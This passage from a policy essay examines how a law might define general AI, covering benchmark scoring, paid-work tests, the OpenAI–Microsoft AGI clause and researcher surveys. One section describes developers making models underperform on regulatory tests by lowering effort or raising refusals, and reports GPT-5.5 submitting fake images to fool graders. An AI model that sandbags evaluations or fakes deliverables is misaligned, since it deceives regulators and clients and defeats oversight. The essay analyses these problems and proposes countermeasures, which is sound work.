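| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
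| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer from stored knowledge without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are for models that are now well out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it work as an agent.

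The lack of newer scores may be partly due to how the test works. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They accept that different graders could reach different totals. They think this approach makes the definition more durable than a fixed set of questions would, and they are probably right, but a company facing a fine would ask why the regulator's total should count for more than its own grader's.

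*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten abilities leave out six physical or sensory domains of the human model. A system that could not change a bandage could therefore score 100 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues left these domains out deliberately, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They also say that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so most university graduates would presumably score lower.

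Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. Speed at copying text and reacting to pictures counts for as much as reasoning. If a legislature doubled the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, the same GPT-5 model would score 66 percent instead of 57.

### Turning ten scores into one answer

Suppose a system scores 90 percent in nine of the ten domains and 0 percent in long-term memory storage. It could not do most jobs unaided, because it would not remember what people had told it the day before. Yet its average score would be 81 percent, which sounds close to human level.

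A geometric mean penalizes the gap much more. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table compares this system with one that has a little memory and one that is mediocre at everything.

| System | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in nine domains, 0% in memory storage | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% in nine domains, 1% in memory storage | 81% | 57% | 1% |
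| 60% in all ten domains | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the law set the threshold for general AI at an average score of 70 percent, only the forgetful system would qualify. If the threshold were a geometric mean of 50 percent, the mediocre system would qualify, and so would the forgetful one once its memory score rose from 0 to 1. No grader can measure memory that precisely, so a geometric mean would be a poor basis for a fine.

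Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, used real scores to argue against averages. In his version of the figures, GPT-5 averages 58 percent. Its geometric mean is 16 percent, which is above zero only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8 percent. His own measure averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does. It gives GPT-5 24 percent and GPT-4 7 percent. He points out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on a hard test of abstract reasoning. But the measure is an integral, which makes it hard to explain to a judge, and a developer could not easily tell which failing had kept its model below the threshold.

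Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90 percent overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. Their definition of AGI avoids this problem because it requires a score of 100 percent, which means full marks in every domain. If a legislator sets a lower threshold, the choice of formula can affect which systems meet it.

A law whose purpose depends on breadth should set a minimum for every domain. This fits the ordinary meaning of "general", and it lets an inspector check ten separate scores instead of one total and tell the developer which of them decided the case. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule of this kind, under which a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any test in that family. A related proposal, *An Operational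 Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), adds numerical conditions, one of which the auditors would publish before the audit period began. A developer would then know the standard in advance, which legal certainty requires. A legislator would do better to adopt the rule without the levels in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, because its "AGI" level requires sustained self-improvement.

A law meant to prevent disasters should not apply only to systems that reach a minimum level in every domain. The forgetful system might still be able to design a virus or attack a power grid, but the law would not cover it because of its poor memory. A developer could also leave out memory to avoid the law. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that such systems might arrive before general AI. A law aimed at those dangers should test for them directly,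 regardless of the system's other abilities.

An inspector testing memory also has to decide whether to test the model alone or together with any notes it keeps. A model with no memory of its own can save notes in a file and read them back the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and don't accept them as the real ability, but a customer who buys the model together with the notes file may not notice the difference. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about general AI, lists the memory conditions, the weights and the rule for combining scores among the choices that the human theory leaves open and that can decide the result. A statute could settle all of these, but its drafters would need to know that they had to make these choices.

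### Tests of paid work

The other approach is to give an AI system a job and see whether anyone would pay for the result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them real freelance commissions, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few had cost more than $10,000. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version.

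An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two pieces of work and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, at least as good as the professional's. The index is the percentage of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as files that wouldn't open or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

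Part of the rise came from better systems built around the models. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for its rivals. Anthropic obtained the November score at a high effort setting, which lets the model do more computing on each task. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found that the model did well only at high effort, which was expensive. A legal threshold based on the index would have to specify the budget and effort setting, or the same model could meet the threshold in one test and miss it in another.

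The standard of success should appeal to lawyers, because courts already decide what a reasonable person would do. The judging also seems practical. Each judge took an average of 11.4 minutes per project in 2025, so three judges would need about 137 hours in total to assess all 240 projects. The reported agreement between judges, 94.4 percent, is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly all the work they saw was bad. A judge who rejected everything without opening the files would have agreed with the others most of the time. Many more decisions will be close when a system passes four projects in ten.

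Even a perfect score would not show that a system could do all remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need teamwork or conversation with a client, such as project management and tutoring, and jobs whose results take time to appear. According to 新智元, the projects do not fit the pattern behind METR's time horizons, in which tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

Another recent test produced a less favorable result than the index. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general ability. Both results can be right, because designing a logo as a freelancer is a different kind of work from a research assistant's weekly tasks. A law that referred to "economically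 valuable work" would have to specify which kind it covered.

### Being right once and being right every time

People who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones, but AI systems' abilities are much less even, which makes any threshold for generality awkward to set. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured this unevenness with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers sampled each model's answers several times, then calculated how often it would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

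| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Astra and Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try, but 29 points apart when all 16 tries must succeed. Some drop in scores is inevitable, because one error in 16 fails the whole group. If Fable's errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about a third of the groups. It passed many more because its errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across the 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

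How a law should measure a model's ability depends on the law's purpose. A rule about dangerous abilities should be based on the model's best attempt, because someone using it to break into a bank's network can try a hundred times and needs only one success. A hospital that relies on a model for every patient needs it to be right every time, so a rule for that use should be based on how consistently it succeeds.

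On the original question in each group, people working without tools were right 90.8 percent of the time, and all four models in the table did better on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants or repeat the questions, so nobody knows how many groups a person would get entirely right. A statute that required human-level consistency would therefore not yet have a measured human score to use as its standard.

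People and models also fail at different things. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors in visual perception. In the larger set of questions that the researchers tried first, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while for models the order was reversed. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested people and models on tasks that require looking around an image step by step. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent. Claude Fable 5, which was much stronger than its rivals at freelance work that month, scored 3.5 percent.

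These tests exaggerate the weakness somewhat. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam is not a fair sample of everyday requests. Morris and colleagues also point out that individual people have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent, so one silly mistake does not disprove general AI. A regulator still has to know how many such mistakes are too many, and in which abilities. Publishing a profile of a system's abilities works better for this purpose, because a rule can then refer only to the abilities that matter to it.

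### When a company's duties depend on the score

Developers usually want the models that researchers test to score well. They can raise a score by training a model on the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to detect this. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and Kelly and colleagues hold back 432 of their 544 questions.

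A company that loses a licence or pays a fine because of a secret exam will want to see the questions, but once its engineers have seen them, the questions are useless for testing the next model. Courts could let outside experts examine the questions under a confidentiality order, as they already do with documents containing trade secrets. The regulator would still need a steady supply of new questions, as the bodies that run medical licensing exams do.

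If a high score brought legal duties, a developer would have an incentive to make its system score low. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to run their full pollution controls only during official tests. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on anything that looked like the government's exam, but it might not need to cheat. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, switching Astra to its low effort setting cut its consistency score from 92.4 to 74.3 percent, and the same change cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 67.6 to 35.3 percent. The study also counts refusals as failures, which lowered the score of Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.4 points, so a company could lower its system's score by making it refuse slightly more often and present the change as caution.

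If a developer wants its system to fail a test, failure is weak evidence that the system lacks the ability being tested. This limits a shortcut from Morris and colleagues, who say a tester can show that a system is not general AI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The shortcut works if everyone is trying to get the best out of the system. Success is strong evidence of ability even if the developer wants the system to fail, because a model can rarely solve a hard new problem by accident.

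Regulators can guard against deliberate failure by choosing the effort setting and the tools themselves, reporting refusals separately from wrong answers, and training the model further to see whether a missing ability appears. They can also compare the official result with the company's internal tests and with what it tells customers, and punish the company for hiding any difference. A law could put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a model above a compute threshold counts as covered until testers have had full access and found otherwise. These measures don't guarantee an honest result, but they make deliberate failure riskier and require more people to keep quiet about it.

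The companies that build AI models also have much of the expertise needed to test them. Google staff wrote both "Levels of AGI" and Humanity's First Exam, and a Google model graded the exam. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this might introduce bias, but there is little sign of it. OpenAI's models took the top two places, and when the researchers had an Anthropic model review the answers marked wrong, it flagged only 3 percent as possibly correct.

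Automated grading is less trustworthy for longer work. When the Center for AI Safety, which runs the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. A regulator would therefore need human specialists for at least some of the grading.

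Anyone can set a test for general AI and announce the result. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declared that general AI was "here" because OpenAI's Astra met a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier. Epoch, using its own standard, would not have hired the latest version of Astra. Neither organisation was wrong by its own test, and a judge would have no legal reason to prefer either. The theory of human cognition behind the ten abilities has an advantage, because psychologists developed it for other purposes and no AI company can revise it. But a statute would still have to appoint a tester, specify the version of the test and give the company a way to appeal.

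## The clause on general AI in the OpenAI and Microsoft contracts

Microsoft promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and received rights to its technology and a share of its revenue. Under the earlier terms of their contract, the arrival of general AI would have had legal and financial effects, including ending some of those rights, so the companies had to settle who would decide that it had arrived. They revised the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026, and OpenAI's president now says that nothing in the contract depends on general AI.

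### OpenAI's definition and its board's decision

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which is still on its website, defines general AI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later took money from investors to pay for computing, but it did not want them to control the most powerful technology it might build. It therefore explained on its website that Microsoft's licences covered only technology that came before general AI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached general AI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* calls this an "escape hatch", because OpenAI could then stop giving Microsoft access to its models.

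The definition suits a charter, where it describes an aim, but using it in a contract requires someone to measure "most". Suppose a system does all desk work better than people but can't do any physical work, and desk work makes up 45 percent of jobs and 60 percent of wages. The system outperforms people at most work if the board counts wages, but not if it counts jobs.

Reporters tend to change the test when they paraphrase it. Fortune (2025) described a system that does most valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a person, which leaves out physical work such as plumbing and requires the system only to match people, not outperform them. Forlini (2026) wrote in a later Fortune article, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that the system had to do all economically valuable work. OpenAI itself has a second definition on its web page *Our vision for the future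 of AGI*, where general AI means systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

A board with the final say can manage without a precise definition, but the other party needs one to challenge the board's decision. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare too early that it had achieved general AI. OpenAI had a motive to do so, because the declaration would have released it from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor. A US court would probably have required the board to act in good faith, but Microsoft would have struggled to prove bad faith while experts honestly disagreed about what the contract's wording meant.

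### The reported profit test

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that, under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve general AI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" all the profit that its first backers, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. Willison, a software developer, quotes the report in a history of the clause.

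If the report is right, the test protected Microsoft from an early declaration, because OpenAI was losing money at the time. But the parties could not have applied it from OpenAI's accounts alone, because a system can have the ability to earn money long before it earns any. Suppose OpenAI releases a system that can make a profit of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion in five years. OpenAI could argue that the system qualified on the day of its release. If a rival then cuts its prices and OpenAI's profit falls to $4 billion a year, reaching $100 billion would take 25 years, and Microsoft could argue that the system no longer qualifies, even though the software has not changed.

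Microsoft presumably wanted a good return before OpenAI could withhold its models. A profit target is a reasonable test of that because it measures the return fairly directly, although profit is a strange measure of intelligence.

### The expert panel

Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, 2025, the board no longer makes the final decision on whether OpenAI has achieved general AI. If OpenAI declared that it had, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* summed this up as "AGI skepticism is now contractual".

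The agreement also limited the consequences of the panel's decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after general AI, so OpenAI could no longer end all of Microsoft's access. But verification would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to expire in 2030. Those rights included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, and a laboratory's strongest models are sometimes internal.

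The announcement did not specify who would appoint the panel, which definition its members would use or how many of them had to agree. The contract may have covered all this, but outsiders could not predict how the panel would decide. The process began with a declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft had little reason to want one, since it would lose money and rights if the panel agreed.

Microsoft gained the right to pursue general AI on its own or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared general AI, its models would be subject to training compute thresholds, which the companies described as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Like the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, these limits could be checked in advance.

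### What changed in April 2026

When OpenAI later announced new funding and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement that the terms of the October agreement had not changed. But OpenAI's plans were becoming hard to fit within those terms. Amazon had said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon but took no legal action.

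On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement. The table compares its published terms with those of the October agreement. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud business.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies general AI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
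| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until general AI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's API on other companies' clouds | Barred until general AI, except for US national security customers | Allowed |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verification or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

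The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Directions on Microsoft takes to mean that the condition about general AI is gone. That seems right, because a payment that ended when a panel verified general AI would depend on technological progress. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the amendment, gives the rate as 20 percent of revenue. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. If both figures are right and the cap covers only payments at that rate, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

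In the year to June 2026, Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, according to a company filing described by 陆 (2026) in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*. Analysts were still asking how much of that sum was for services.

In their April statement, the companies didn't explain what happened to the research rights or to the compute thresholds on Microsoft's own work, both of which had depended partly on general AI. They may have removed these provisions, or kept them and announced only the main changes. The best public evidence comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches. If he was describing the whole contract, no right or payment in it still depends on general AI. The published terms confirm this for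 the revenue share, the licence and the choice of cloud, but not for the research rights.

OpenAI was also giving general AI less prominence when describing its purpose. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a set of principles. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them less concerned with a future general AI than the 2018 charter had been.

### Brockman's announcement and the replies

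Brockman made the remark on September 3, 2026, at a briefing on GPT-6 Astra, a new model that can operate ordinary computer programs by itself. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached general AI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI did not officially call Astra general AI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

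Earlier in the year, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Brockman had said that "we are 80 percent of the way" to AGI (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*). He explained that the models were already capable but "not fully connected to the world". He chose Astra because it can use computers, which supplies some of that connection.

But Brockman was vague about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he expected most people's threshold for general AI to fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, according to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. Under the October terms, the choice between those models could have moved the end of the revenue share by months and cost one side or the other perhaps billions of dollars.

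Brockman's announcement had no apparent legal effect. Under the April agreement, the payments no longer depended on technological progress, and his personal opinion as president was not a declaration by the company. Had OpenAI made a formal declaration under the October terms, the payments would have continued until the panel agreed. Under the original clause, the board could have adopted Brockman's view and withheld Astra from Microsoft. The announcement doesn't change OpenAI's duties under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, because those laws have no category for general AI.

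OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors might later accuse it of exaggerating. They would have a weak case over this announcement, because US courts seldom hold companies liable for praise too vague to prove false. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called general AI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that it had become a marketing term.

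Altman had said much the same shortly before the launch. According to Information Age, he called general AI an "irrelevant marketing term" and denied that declaring that it had been achieved would have any significance. He was right about the published payment terms by then, though he would have been wrong a year earlier. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine that the term still mattered to OpenAI for raising money. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed with Brockman that general AI had arrived. Nvidia sells the chips that train such models, so it also benefits from excitement about general AI.

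Much of the argument was about evidence. Forlini reports that Astra scored 66 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and 99.9 percent with a better set of tools. OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra's results meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was general AI. Walsh pointed out that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, given the easy questions that even an updated Astra later got wrong in Humanity's First Exam.

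The launch offered less evidence on the charter definition, which is about work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that OpenAI had left out one of its own benchmarks of economically valuable work. In *Information Age*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both of OpenAI's definitions. She said that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She concluded that nobody could establish that Astra was general AI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by.

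### What legislators could copy

OpenAI and Microsoft could afford very good lawyers and had billions of dollars at stake, yet they did not settle on a test of general AI that either side could apply alone. By April 2026 they had fixed the main terms by dates and a sum of money, which both sides can check. A legislature that attaches fines to the phrase "general AI" and leaves companies to work out whether it applies to them risks the same difficulty.

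The episode is weaker evidence against expert panels, because OpenAI never sent the panel a declaration to verify, and the companies had other reasons to rewrite the contract, including OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon. Panels and appointed experts make vague terms workable in other contracts. For example, builders are often paid when an independent engineer certifies that the work is substantially complete, and accountants settle disputes about the price of a company after its sale.

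Under the October agreement, the payments were to stop when the panel verified general AI, not when general AI arrived, so neither company could have broken the contract by misjudging the moment. The same approach would work well in a statute. A developer's duties could start 90 days after a panel's finding, so the developer would know exactly when it had to comply. This answers much of the objection about legal certainty. However, waiting for a finding delays the duties, and if the law is meant to prevent a disaster, the finding may come too late.

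The panel would still need a written test. Johnson and Huang looked at the same model in the same month and disagreed, and a panel that included both would have had no agreed standard for deciding between them. Two companies can replace a bad test as soon as both want to, as OpenAI and Microsoft did after six months. A legislature usually takes longer, and the developers it regulates have not agreed to accept the panel's judgment.

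A proxy can also work if it measures what the rule is meant to address. The reported profit test would have been a poor safety rule, because a company could make $100 billion from narrow AI that sells advertising, while a laboratory that gave away a far more dangerous system might never make a profit. A fixed date has a similar weakness as a safety rule. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace an uncertain event with the year 2030 because they were dividing money. If the panel would have verified general AI in 2028, Microsoft may get two extra years of payments, and if it would have taken until 2035, OpenAI saves five years of payments. A government worried about what general AI might do can't substitute a date in the same way, because the date in a statute doesn't control when the danger arises.

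A statute should also not copy the rule that the developer starts the process. OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, but a developer that faced audits and fines would have a strong reason not to make one, and its president would probably stop telling reporters that the AGI era had begun. The panel would therefore need the power to open a case itself and to examine models that the developer has not released.

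## Surveys that asked AI researchers when general AI will arrive

Surveys of AI researchers give lawmakers opinions from people with less at stake than Brockman or Huang. The best-known result comes from an October 2023 survey, in which researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. They gave machines the same chance of being able to do every job by 2116.

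### The early surveys

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose "never" and another 41 percent chose more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own larger survey from 2012 and 2013.

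Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies (31 percent). They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid the associations of "artificial general intelligence", and defined it as a system that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the ones that most people work in. One expert replied that it was impossible to say what a typical human was.

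Half the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The average year given for a 50 percent chance was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none in the past. This average excludes the seven people who answered "never".

The median also depended on who replied:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance |
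|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of a conference on general AI made up a fifth of those invited but two fifths of those who replied. Their median forecast was the same as the overall median. They had also met Müller and Bostrom, who hosted the conference.

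The writer Martin Ford ran a more informal survey for his 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*. He asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which general AI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. The earliest answer, 2029, came from Ray Kurzweil, and the latest, 2200, came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They were the only two who let Ford print their names beside their answers. Ford's average is 18 years later than Müller and Bostrom's average, which is the like-for-like comparison, and 59 years later than their median.

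Ford's figure is an example of how such numbers reach policymakers. Snyder Caron and Gupta cited a news story about his book in their submission to Canada's privacy commissioner. A regulator who followed the footnote would have found an average of 18 guesses, most of them anonymous, from people who each decided for themselves what general AI meant.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led three much larger surveys of people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey.

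| Survey | People invited | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found working email addresses for 18,459 authors and offered each $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They kept it that short by asking only random subsets of the respondents most of the questions.

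The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed the same, but its new definition was much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour meant that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions asked when the machines would be feasible, not when employers would use them, and both excluded work that depends on being human, such as sitting on a jury.

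Full automation and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are nearly the same event, because a job is made up of tasks. If a machine can do each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it can do the surgeon's job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the 2023 respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so one unusual sample can't explain it. Most of the 2023 respondents answered only one of the two questions, so they had no chance to notice the conflict.

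Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but the earlier questions may help explain it. Before the question on full automation, respondents predicted when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question didn't follow any questions like these. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

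The word "occupation" may also lead respondents to give later dates, even when the question concerns a single job. Their combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons, and of AI researchers, later than the year in which machines would do every task better than people, which is inconsistent if a job is a set of tasks. Perhaps people who read about a surgeon's job think of the whole role, including reassuring patients and managing colleagues, but think of something closer to a benchmark when they read about a task. Respondents most often named computer and mathematical work, which includes their own, as the category containing the last jobs to be automated.

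The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the question on full automation did not. Someone who thought a world war likely might therefore give a later date for full automation, but this is unlikely to account for most of the 69-year gap.

Another part of the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had moved towards human ability in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. However, AI could reach human level in translation and image recognition and still be unable to do a plumber's job. The warm-up questions may also have improved the answers by reminding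 people of work they would otherwise have forgotten. The survey can't show which date better represents what researchers believed, and many of them may not have had a firm belief.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues tested another effect of wording. They asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was to arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a clear view should give consistent answers to both questions. But the first group put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

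The difference between the two versions is too large to be due to chance, since each was randomly assigned to more than 800 respondents. A similar difference appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published figure of 2047 combines the two versions, so it depends partly on the decision to give each to half the sample. If everyone had received the version that asks for years, the published figure would have been 2040.

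Question wording explains only part of the differences between results. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. Both surveys asked the same questions, and researchers from the two original conferences answered much like those from the new venues. Even the wording that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than the combined forecast of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have changed their minds.

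Researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of 18 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, even though they had become more optimistic about when machines would be able to do every task.

### How thousands of answers become one curve

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points, then averaged the curves year by year. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047.

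A small example shows how this differs from other ways of combining answers. Suppose three researchers give these probabilities:

| Researcher | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Chloe | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| **Average** | **20%** | **42%** | **53%** | **80%** |

The averaged curve reaches 50 percent in about 2048. The middle researcher, Ben, gives 2050. The average of the three researchers' 50 percent years (2030, 2050 and 2100) is 2060. A journalist could report 2048, 2050 or 2060 as the year experts expect general AI.

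If Chloe says "never" instead, the averaged curve crosses 50 percent in about 2052 and the middle answer is still 2050, but the three answers can no longer be averaged. Müller and Bostrom left such answers out of their averages. In 2023, Grace and colleagues kept them and entered "never" as 100 million years.

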